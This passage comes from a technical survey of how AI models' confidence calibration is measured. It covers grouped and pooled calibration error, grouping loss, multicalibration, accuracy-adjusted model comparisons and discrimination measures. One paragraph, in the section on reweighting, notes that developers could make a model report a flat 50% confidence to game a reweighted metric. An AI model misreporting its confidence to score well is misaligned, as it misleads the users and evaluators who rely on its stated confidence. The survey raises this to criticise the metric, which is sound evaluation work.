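| Choice between 12 options | 270 | 95% | 72% | +0.22 |
| Score with 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 67% | 58% | +0.08 |

The pooled ECE for these 1,040 questions is 0.072. The groups' absolute gaps, weighted by the number of questions, average about 0.10. A group's ECE can't be smaller than its absolute gap, so pooling must have cancelled out at least about 0.03 of calibration error.

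The paper reports a larger contrast, with an ECE of 0.073 for all 1,065 questions and an average ECE of 0.143 over four groups. But this average weights the groups equally, even though one has only 25 questions. On that group, a calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.20 or more about one time in 20. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the weighting and from noise.

The cancellation matters when developers try to correct the model. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. With a separate temperature for each group, the average ECE of the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073. Part of the problem may come from a setting in the released model that divides the scores for 12-option questions by 0.5 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more extreme.

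The groups also need different thresholds. With a single threshold meant to limit errors to 10%, Laya could answer only 6.9% of the questions, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. With a separate threshold for each group and the same confidences, it could answer 45.4% of the questions, and 10.3% of those answers were wrong. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so the figures may not apply to real requests.

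A pooled figure can also hide a large error that affects only a small share of the data. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a program that reads the first steps of a coding agent's work and predicts, with a stated confidence, whether the agent will succeed. For each of ten agents, Cao trained the program on the other nine and applied it to the remaining one, using 500 software tasks.

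The program predicted success with at least 95% confidence in 2,465 runs. Its mean confidence was 96.6%, and 94.6% of the runs succeeded, a gap of only 1.9 points. But for the agent gpt-5-mini, 78.3% of 235 such runs succeeded, a gap of 18.6 points. There were about 48 more failures than the program's confidence implied, and about 44 of these came from gpt-5-mini. The other nine agents together have a gap of about 0.2 points, so the pooled gap is small mainly because gpt-5-mini contributed less than a tenth of the predictions.

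Cao also tested whether such differences between agents were common. For each of the 45 pairs, he trained one program on the other eight agents and applied it to both members of the pair, so that differences in training couldn't explain the result. The median difference between the two agents' gaps was 1.8 points for predictions of success, well below the 5 points he had set in advance as evidence of broad variation. But gpt-5-mini's gap remained large in all nine of its pairs, with a median of 13.8 points after he corrected for its different success rate. On a second benchmark, the program's confidence was never high enough to predict success for gpt-5-mini, so Cao could not test whether the error would recur.

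Language can create similar groups. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) examines small classifiers that predict, before a model answers, whether it will be right. When the researchers trained these on English alone, the same prediction corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Training on several languages reduced the differences but didn't remove them. According to the paper, two systems can have similar average ECEs even if one is overconfident in every language and the other has opposite errors in different languages.

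### When base rates look like skill

Pooling groups with different base rates can make a forecaster look more skilful without changing its calibration. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates this with two imaginary islands where nobody can predict the weather, so a forecaster can only give the usual frequency for each island.

Suppose it is warm on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, and the forecaster always gives 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The Brier skill score compares the forecaster with someone who knows only the base rate:

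skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ Brier score from always giving the base rate).

On each island, the forecaster and the base rate both have a Brier score of 0.09, so the forecaster's skill is 0. If an evaluator pools the islands, the base rate becomes 50%, and always forecasting it gives a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster's score is still 0.09, so its skill appears to be 0.64. Pooling also raises the chance that a random warm day received a higher forecast than a random cold day, counting ties as half, from 50% to 90%.

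The forecaster is calibrated on each island and on both together. Whether its apparent skill is an artifact depends on what the user already knows. The forecasts help someone who doesn't know which island they refer to, but not someone who does. Similarly, a language model might give 0.9 on every geography question and 0.1 on every mathematics question, and be right at those rates. Its confidence would separate right from wrong answers well over the whole test, but it wouldn't help a user decide which geography answers to check.

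Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real rainfall forecasts covering 25 winters in the United States. They calculated the equitable threat score, which should be 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The pooled score was about 0.415, but when they divided the country into six groups of places with similar rainfall frequencies, the average of the groups' scores was about 0.28. In their conference paper *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, they call the problem an example of Simpson's paradox.

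Pooling can also give some groups much more weight than their share of the data. In one simulation, two islands supplied equally many days, but the event was about ten times as common on the second. The threat score was −0.002 on the first island and 0.53 on the second. The combined score was 0.50, because over 98% of the correctly forecast events came from the second island.

Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for each group, then averaging the results if a single number is needed. This method becomes unreliable when groups are small. Another solution is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median, but this changes the question the forecaster has to answer.

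### Equal confidence, unequal chances

In an example from *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, a model gives every patient a diagnosis with 60% confidence. It tells half the patients they have one disease, and 20% of these diagnoses are right. It tells the other half they have a different disease, and all of these diagnoses are right. Overall, 60% of diagnoses are right, so the ordinary ECE is 0. But patients also see which disease the model predicted, and for each disease the confidence is off by 40 percentage points.

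Top-label calibration rules this out:

P(right | predicted label, confidence p) = p.

The corresponding error is 0.4 in this example. It cannot be smaller than ordinary ECE, by the same argument as for groups of questions. For four image classifiers tested on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, it was often two to three times as large as ordinary ECE.

That ratio is weak evidence on its own, because smaller groups have a higher noise floor. Dividing a bin's answers equally between ten labels raises the noise floor by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. In one classifier's 0.5 to 0.6 confidence bin, overall accuracy matched confidence, but accuracy was about 20% for one predicted label and 90% for another. About 92% of images were in the top bin, so with the usual 10,000 test images, the other bins averaged about ten images per label. Chance alone would often change the accuracy of such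 a small group by 16 points. The top bin provides better evidence. Its overall gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1 point, but the gap for one label with roughly 800 images was about 5 points, far more than noise would explain.

Grouping loss measures this problem without reference to labels. Let s be the confidence, c the accuracy among all cases with that confidence, and q the true probability for a particular case. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, use a formula that divides the expected Brier score into three parts:

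Brier score = mean of (s − c)² + mean of (c − q)² + mean of q(1 − q).

The first part is the calibration loss, which a calibration curve can reveal. The second is the grouping loss, which is zero only if all cases with the same confidence have the same true probability. The third comes from randomness in the outcomes. In the disease example, the three parts are 0, 0.16 and 0.08. For model B in the first table, they are 0, 0.01 and 0.20.

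Ordinary recalibration can't remove grouping loss. It maps every confidence of 0.7 to the same new value, so it can't lower model B's confidence to 0.6 for one group and raise it to 0.8 for the other.

Nobody can calculate grouping loss exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown. But if evaluators split the answers with confidence 0.7 into two halves and find accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that confidence must be at least 0.01, apart from noise. Finer splits can reveal more of the loss but also add noise. If every answer with confidence 0.8 has exactly an 80% chance of being right, the accuracies of groups of 30 answers will still have a standard deviation of about 7 points. A simple estimate would then give a grouping loss of 0.005, even though the true loss is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the expected noise, choose the splits using one half of the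 data, and measure the loss on the other half.

They found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. The loss remained after recalibration. One recalibrated classifier had an overall calibration curve close to the diagonal but was strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. On the standard ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, they found grouping loss in a language model that sorted questions by topic when it was tested on five new topics, but detected none on the five it had been trained on.

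### Groups that nobody has defined

Evaluators can split answers by language or subject, but the model's errors may depend on other properties. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to look beyond such categories. It measured how close each image was to its ten nearest neighbours in a classifier's internal representation, then compared typical and unusual images that had received similar confidence.

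In over 80% of 504 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy differed significantly between usual and unusual images. At equal confidence, most classifiers were less accurate on the unusual ones. Temperature scaling made little difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who found almost no grouping loss on the same kind of photographs. Xiong and colleagues compared about 20,000 images of each kind, enough to detect differences of around 1 point, whereas grouping loss squares the differences, so small ones add almost nothing to it.

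Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, use the data to determine the groups. For each question, they subtract the model's confidence from the outcome, then average the differences over similar questions. A negative average indicates overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. A small neural network determines which questions count as similar. It takes the language model's internal representation of each question and learns to rearrange the questions so that these averages are as far from zero as possible.

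The network could achieve this by placing every question on its own, where the average would only reflect whether a single answer happened to be right. To prevent this, the training penalises neighbourhoods whose weights add up to fewer than 20 questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose the other settings by testing whether using the averages to correct confidences on new questions improves the Brier score. In a simulation with three groups whose errors cancelled, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, although the method was given no information about the groups.

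They applied the method to 12 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. All were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Three of the four datasets contained multiple-choice exam questions. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Confidence came from token probabilities. They used 80% of each dataset to learn the groups, 10% to choose settings and 10% to measure the errors.

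For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, questions with an estimated error of more than 5 points were split into an overconfident group and an underconfident group. In 18 combinations, the worse group had a smoothed calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the dataset as a whole. This group contained 41% of the test questions on average, so the hidden errors were not limited to rare cases. In 16 other combinations, the difference was at most 0.013. Hidden miscalibration therefore seems to be common but not universal.

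Correcting confidences with these estimates reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident groups. Methods that used only confidence improved the overall curve but often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good. The groups can be hard to describe. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, each group contained a mix of subjects, so a warning about particular subjects would have missed much of the problem.

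### Searching long enough finds miscalibration in noise

An evaluator who examines many small groups of answers will find large gaps between confidence and accuracy even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to 5,000 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right. If the evaluator divides them into 100 groups of 50, about 11 groups will have a gap of at least 10 points, and the largest gap will be about 16 points on average. Reporting only the group with the largest gap would make the model seem seriously miscalibrated.

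In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results, the worse group for Gemma 3 1B on MMLU-Pro had an error 0.11 higher than the whole dataset, so this combination is one of the 18 above. But the group contained only 0.7% of the test questions, or about eight, and a calibrated model would often show an error that large on so few answers.

They tested six combinations for this problem by shuffling the labels in the data used to learn the groups. With shuffled labels, the search can't learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. They ran it 20 times per combination and measured errors on test data with the correct labels:

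| Model and dataset | Extra error in the worse group | Same, after learning from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, HH-RLHF | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 3 3B, HH-RLHF | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HH-RLHF | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3 8B, HH-RLHF | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MedMCQA | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real search found larger errors than the shuffled one in all six cases, so noise is unlikely to explain these results. But for the two Qwen models, nearly half of the extra error also appeared after shuffling. Some of this may not be noise, because shuffling also breaks the link between confidence and outcome. The search may then be separating confident answers from unconfident ones, which can have different errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose the six because they had already shown moderate or strong hidden miscalibration,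 so the test is weaker evidence about the other 42.

The simplest protection is to look for groups in one part of the data and test them in another. If an evaluator has 100 answers in each of 100 groups, all with confidence near 0.8, they can use the first 50 answers in each group to pick the most suspicious group. Its gap in the other 50 will be zero on average if the model is calibrated, and a gap above 11 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing all 100 groups on all their answers would require a gap of about 14 points, because the threshold has to allow for 100 chances of a false alarm. Splitting the data lowers the threshold, but it works only if the first half identifies the right group.

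*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) applies a more general test, published by Feng and colleagues in 2023, to systems that detect skin cancer. The evaluator trains several models on one part of the data to predict where the system's probabilities are too low or too high. To test for probabilities that are too low, the evaluator takes the cases in the other part where a model predicts this error. For each case, they multiply the size of the predicted error by the actual error, then add up the products.

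If the predictions reflect real miscalibration, the two errors tend to have the same sign, so the sum of their products is large. If the predictions reflect noise, the products tend to cancel. The test uses the largest result from any of the prediction models, so its threshold must allow for the number of models tried. A positive result shows that at least one group is miscalibrated but doesn't identify which. To find likely miscalibrated groups, the evaluator can change one patient characteristic at a time and see how much the result changes.

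Searching for miscalibration doesn't help with a group that is almost absent from the data. One of the two skin cancer datasets had 603 images, with too few from people with darker skin to test calibration for them, so Dominique and colleagues had to limit that part of the analysis to the two lightest of six skin types.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in every group on a chosen list as well as overall. For each group G and confidence p,

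P(right | confidence p, member of G) = p,

within a stated tolerance. The groups can overlap, so a question can count as both "biology" and "written in Spanish". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* introduced this idea, along with a method for achieving it.

The method looks for a group and confidence level where the gap exceeds the tolerance, and subtracts the gap from those confidences. It then repeats the search, because correcting one group can change the gaps in overlapping groups. Correcting a gap g in a share w of all answers lowers the Brier score on the data by w × g². The score can't fall below zero, so the process eventually ends if very small groups are excluded. For model B, two corrections would change the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 in group 1 and to 0.8 in group 2, lowering the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20.

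The result depends on which groups are used, because opposite errors can cancel within a group as they can in the whole dataset. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a group whose measured error is small even though the model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. The paper therefore groups answers by the model's written reasoning as well as by topic. This should help if some kinds of reasoning are more reliable than others on the same topic.

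Longer lists require more data. According to Dominique and colleagues, such methods typically need at least tens or hundreds of thousands of samples for their guarantees to hold. With less data, the corrections can do harm. For a group of 50 answers with confidence near 0.8, the measured gap has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the true gap is smaller than that, subtracting the measured gap makes the confidences worse on average.

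## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

More accurate models often have lower calibration error. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that part of this advantage is unfair, because accuracy affects a model's score even if its confidence stays the same. They therefore equalize two models' accuracies before comparing their calibration, which often reverses the ranking.

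These reversals occur when both models answer the same questions, unlike those that come from different mixes of questions. They can help explain why one model is better calibrated than another, but they don't show that the original ranking was wrong, because accuracy is part of the definition of calibration.

### The argument that accuracy distorts rankings

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right on a share a of the questions. Then

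ECE = |a − q|,

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q).

A model that always gives 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.40 if it is right 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues regard the confidence behaviour of two such models as identical, so they attribute the whole difference in ECE to accuracy.

Their general version lets confidence vary. It assumes that two models have the same distribution of confidence among their right answers, and the same distribution among their wrong answers, but differ in how often they are right. Let μ₁ be the mean confidence on right answers and μ₀ the mean on wrong ones. If both models are overconfident in every bin, the less accurate model's ECE is higher by

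(difference in accuracy) × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

Yang and colleagues present this as an "illustrative sufficient case" and don't claim that real models differ only in accuracy.

They also compared eight pairs of models on five question sets. Across these 40 comparisons, the differences in accuracy and in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. But this doesn't show that ECE unfairly favors the more accurate model. An overconfident model's ECE is roughly its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so we would expect a negative correlation even if ECE ranked every pair correctly.

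### Three ways to make accuracies equal

Yang and colleagues propose three comparisons:

- The same-outcome comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- The reweighted comparison keeps every answer but changes how much right and wrong answers count, until the more accurate model has the other's accuracy.
- The shared-candidate comparison asks both models how likely each of their two answers is to be right, so both judge the same answers.

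For the reweighted comparison, let a be the more accurate model's accuracy and t the other model's. Each of the more accurate model's right answers gets a weight of t ÷ a, and each of its wrong answers gets a weight of (1 − t) ÷ (1 − a).

The study tested 14 configurations of open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families. Some pairs of configurations differed in model size, and others in whether or how long the same model reasoned before answering. The five question sets covered general knowledge, recent facts, expert science, logical reasoning and academic problems. The study measured confidence in three ways: the model's stated confidence in its answer, the probability it assigned to the answer being true, and the share of ten sampled answers that matched the first.

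A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the lower calibration error on all answers has the higher error after the adjustment. For pairs that differed in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the comparison, the score and the kind of confidence. For pairs that differed in reasoning, it reached 65%. Each rate for model size is based on only 15 cases, from three pairs on five question sets.

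Of 720 comparisons, 265 reversed. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 remained reversed in at least 95% of the samples, so chance can't explain all the reversals. But an adjustment that distorts calibration would also produce stable reversals.

The following results compare Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each cell gives the smaller model's ECE first, in percentage points.

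| Questions and confidence | Accuracy | All answers | Reweighted | Same outcome | Shared candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, stated | 41%, 72% | 32.8, 20.6 | 32.8, 40.0 | 27.0, 27.6 | 28.4, 18.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, stated | 49%, 72% | 44.8, 23.0 | 44.8, 43.6 | 28.3, 28.0 | 34.2, 31.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, agreement of samples | 49%, 72% | 13.6, 6.3 | 13.6, 19.4 | 6.1, 13.4 | 8.9, 9.7 |

The larger model has the lower ECE on all answers in every row. In the first row, the reweighted comparison reverses the ranking by 7 points and the same-outcome comparison by only 0.6, but both count as reversals. In the second, reweighting shrinks the larger model's lead from 22 points to 1. In the third, the smaller model does better in all three comparisons.

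### Accuracy is part of calibration

A model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time really is less miscalibrated than one that gives the same confidence and is right 60% of the time. Someone who relies on the first model will be wrong one time in ten, compared with four times in ten for the second, which should have given 60% confidence.

The same objection applies to the general version of the argument. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with confidence p is right are

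[a ÷ (1 − a)] × (share of right answers with confidence p ÷ share of wrong answers with confidence p).

If two models share both distributions of confidence, the second factor is the same for both. When their accuracies differ, their odds of being right therefore differ at every confidence, so they can't both be calibrated. In this example, each model answers 1,000 questions, and gives 0.8 confidence to 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones:

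| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| Right answers at 0.8 | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 450 (53%) |
| Right answers at 0.3 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 550 (11%) |
| ECE, all answers | 0 | 0.225 |
| ECE, both at 30% accuracy | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Suppose model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is badly overconfident. If A's answers are reweighted to have the same mix of confidences and outcomes as B's, the two models get the same calibration score, and the adjustment has removed a real difference between them.

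Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, where researchers adjust for confounders. A confounder influences both the treatment and the result, as when sicker patients are more likely to receive a drug. Correctness instead depends on which model answers the question, and it in turn affects the calibration error. Adjusting for such an intermediate step hides part of the effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with equal blood pressure after treatment would make it look useless. Yang and colleagues themselves describe some of the gains from reasoning as "mediated by improved answer accuracy".

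### Reweighting makes calibrated models look miscalibrated

Reweighting answers by correctness selects on the outcome. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.8 confidence on every question and is right 80% of the time. To lower its accuracy to 50%, an evaluator gives each right answer a weight of 0.625 and each wrong one a weight of 2.5. The ratio of these weights, the retention ratio, is 1/4, so the odds of a right answer fall from 4:1 to 1:1. The model's confidence is still 0.8, so it now appears overconfident by 30 percentage points.

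The false gap is smaller if the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because its mean confidence then falls too as wrong answers gain weight. For any calibrated model,

false gap = (reduction in accuracy) × Brier score ÷ [a(1 − a)],

where a is the original accuracy. Since a(1 − a) is the Brier score of a calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence, the fraction is 1 for such a model and 0 for one that knows exactly which of its answers are right.

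This formula helps explain the last row of the Qwen results. The larger model had an accuracy of 71.6% and a Brier score of 0.128, and the adjustment lowered its accuracy by 22.6 points. A perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy and Brier score would show a false gap of 0.226 × 0.128 ÷ 0.203, or about 14 points. This is more than the smaller model's ECE of 13.6, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored worse in the reweighted comparison.

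The formula also predicts more reversals when accuracies are further apart. Yang and colleagues found that reversals were more common once the difference exceeded 10 points, although the rate didn't keep rising beyond that. They interpret this as evidence that accuracy distorts the original scores, but the pattern would be similar if the adjustment distorted them.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to prove that calibrated forecasts can look biased when they are grouped by outcome. Items that sold nothing all had forecasts above zero, so a manager who looks only at these items will find every forecast too high, even if the forecasts are calibrated. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) likewise says that grouping by outcome is problematic but grouping by forecast is not.

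Selecting by outcome also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their confidence. If evaluators reweight the answers of the calibrated model above to 50% accuracy, its developers can reduce its ECE from 0.30 to 0 by making it always report 50% confidence. The model would then be underconfident by 30 points on its unweighted answers.

Two calibrated models can even rank differently depending on the adjustment. Suppose model A always gives 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, model B always gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent:

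| ECE | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0 | 0 |
| Both reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both reweighted to 80% accuracy | 0 | 0.20 |
| Same outcome | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Both models are right on 48% of questions and both are wrong on 8%, so accuracy among same-outcome questions is 86%. On these questions, both models look underconfident, B much more so. Reweighting to 60% accuracy instead makes A look worse. The target accuracy can also change which model has the better Brier score, because it sets the relative weight of confidence errors on right and wrong answers.

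### What the adjusted comparisons can show

Yang and colleagues accept ECE and the Brier score as useful summaries for a single model, and don't present their three comparisons as replacements for calibration error. They also say their findings don't show that larger or reasoning models are poorly calibrated. They intend the comparisons to be read together. The conclusion is stable if the comparisons agree, and otherwise depends on what the evaluator holds equal.

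This defence works if evaluators report the adjusted scores as answers to different questions:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| ECE on all answers | How far can users trust each model's stated confidence on these questions? |
| Reweighted | How would the scores compare if the models were right equally often but kept the same confidence on right and wrong answers? |
| Same outcome | Which model is more confident when both are right, and when both are wrong? |
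| Shared candidates | Which model gives better probabilities when both judge the same answers? |

The reweighted result is hypothetical and doesn't predict how a model would behave on harder questions, because a well-calibrated model would be less confident on them.

The second row of the Qwen results shows how an adjusted comparison can be useful. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidences were about 94% and 95%. The larger model is better calibrated for users because its answers are right 72% of the time instead of 49%, but it is no more cautious. A developer who wants to know whether training improved the model's ability to express doubt would learn more from the adjusted comparison than from the 22-point difference in ECE.

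The same-outcome comparison is most informative when evaluators report results separately for questions both models get right and questions both get wrong. If a larger model is more confident than a smaller one on questions both get wrong, it may be more dangerous to rely on for such questions, even if its overall ECE is lower. The comparison kept at least 55% of the questions in every case and typically 78%.

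The shared-candidate comparison doesn't select answers by whether they are right, so a calibrated judge has no false gap on the answers it judges. But judging another model's answers is a different task from judging its own, and a model calibrated on one task may not be calibrated on the other. The pool of answers also changes with each pair of models.

The advice to use reweighting as the default is harder to defend. Yang and colleagues recommend it because it uses all the answers and matches the same-outcome comparison in 79% of cases on whether a ranking reverses. Each method reverses about 40% of rankings, so they would match about half the time by chance. The observed rate is higher than that, but both methods select by outcome, so they can have the same distortion.

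*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes ranking models by conditional kernel calibration error, which compares the distribution of outcomes given each forecast with the forecast itself. This measure depends less than others on how often a model uses each forecast, and it ranked models more consistently in the paper's experiments. Because it conditions on the forecast, it avoids the problem of selecting by outcome.

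### The Brier score follows accuracy more closely

An earlier study came to a different conclusion about accuracy and calibration error. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether common safety measures mostly reflect how capable a model is. They compared accuracy with two scores, both arranged so that a positive correlation means that more accurate models do better:

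| Models and questions | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| Base models, MMLU | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 15.2% | 98.5% |

They explain the difference by splitting the expected Brier score into the calibration loss from the previous section and the mean of c(1 − c), where c is the accuracy among answers with a given confidence. The second term is small whenever accuracy is high. It can't exceed 0.0475 for a model that is right 95% of the time, but can reach 0.24 for one that is right 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore call it "highly misleading" to compare the calibration of different models by Brier score, and recommend RMS calibration error instead.

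The weak correlations that Ren and colleagues found don't contradict the −0.67 that Yang and colleagues found. They compared dozens of models from many developers, and differences in training may have affected calibration more than differences in accuracy did. Yang and colleagues compared pairs within the same family, which probably removed much of the variation in training. Also, higher accuracy reduces calibration error only if a model is overconfident.

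Accuracy and good scores are more closely linked in newer models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times on 200 private questions about spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known books and facts that a model could hardly know. More accurate models tended to score better, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 for the Brier score and 0.81 for ECE. The 15 models include three reasoning settings of GPT-5, so they aren't fully independent. ECE is also noisy on 200 questions. A calibrated model with confidences spread evenly over ten bins would score about 0.07 from noise alone, and the seven lowest ECEs were between 0.067 and 0.091.

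The two models with the best Brier scores had the same score for different reasons:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| Brier score | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Brier score if confidence always equalled overall accuracy | 0.182 | 0.143 |
| Brier skill score | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| ECE | 0.069 | 0.086 |

Gemini got more questions right, while Claude's confidence beat a constant forecast by a larger margin. A ranking by Brier score alone doesn't show this difference. The skill score shows it without selecting a subset of answers, although it still combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

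However, a more accurate model can have a worse Brier score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69% of the time but scored 0.213, worse than the 0.1875 of someone who guesses at random among four options and always gives 25% confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The other is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. The second model has a higher ECE, 0.16 against 0, but a lower Brier score, 0.074 against 0.090. Users could also identify all its wrong answers by their 60% confidence.

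### Lower confidence or better discrimination

To measure directly how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, evaluators usually use AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for uninformative confidence and 1 for perfect separation. Changing the relative weight of right and wrong answers doesn't change AUROC, because it always compares one of each. Lowering every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it either, although that can greatly reduce an overconfident model's ECE.

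Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used this difference to test a method for making coding agents less overconfident. Three models each attempted 100 software tasks, then reviewed the resulting code and estimated the probability that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, but its average estimate was 73%. In a second version, the researchers told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. ECE fell for all three models, but the reasons seem to differ:

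| Model | Drop in confidence, successes | Drop in confidence, failures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

GPT's confidence fell almost equally on successes and failures, so the instruction made it more cautious without helping it find failures. The improvement in calibration was real, but a simple correction could have achieved the same. Kaddour and colleagues report an ECE of 0.01 after applying Platt scaling to the original estimates. This is below the noise floor for 100 tasks, even with a single bin, so they may have fitted and tested the correction on the same data.

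For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests better discrimination. But the difference wasn't statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09), and Gemini had only 22 successes.

The agents' estimates during a task show that calibration error can fall even when confidence doesn't separate successes from failures any better, as with the random-confidence baseline for Humanity's Last Exam. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a task, Claude's mean confidence fell from 58% to 17% and its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, close to chance.

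The M-ratio, a related measure from psychology, compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the person performs the task. A value of 1 means confidence uses all the information available for the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this approach for AI systems where possible, but notes that recent work has challenged the claim that the ratio is independent of task performance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes several adaptations for language models. The original method requires a choice between two alternatives, and Cacioli shows that applying it to open-ended questions keeps the ratio near 1 by construction, however well the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers.

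He instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right, as a share of the total uncertainty:

information score = I(correct; confidence) ÷ H(correct).

Here H is the entropy of the outcomes and I is the mutual information between outcome and confidence. The score is 0 if confidence reveals nothing and 1 if it fully separates right from wrong answers. Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, using token probabilities as confidence. These are the results for two of them on TriviaQA:

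| Model | Accuracy | Information score | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 | 80.1% |

Keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26 points and Gemma's by 17. Gemma is more accurate with or without this selection, but Llama's confidence is more useful for deciding which of its own answers to keep.

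Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that, among four models, the more accurate ones had less informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1. The scoring software had caused much of this pattern. It often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence dropped from most informative to third. The correlation weakened to −0.8 on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second question set, so he withdrew the claim.

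## Deciding whether a biased curve is real

An evaluator who sees a bent calibration curve can test the possible explanations in order, starting with the ones that are cheapest to check:

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Name the forecaster, event and population | Whether the data fit the claim | Whether the forecaster is calibrated |
| Plot each source separately | Which sources have gaps, and whether opposite gaps cancel | Why a source has a gap |
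| Simulate a calibrated forecaster | Whether chance and the analysis could produce the curve | Whether the simulation's assumptions are right |
| Calculate the retention ratio that would explain the gap | How strong selection would have to be | How strong it was |
| Test a correction on fresh, unselected data | Whether the forecaster is miscalibrated on the population in the claim | That it is calibrated, if the correction doesn't help |

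### Check the claim, then each source

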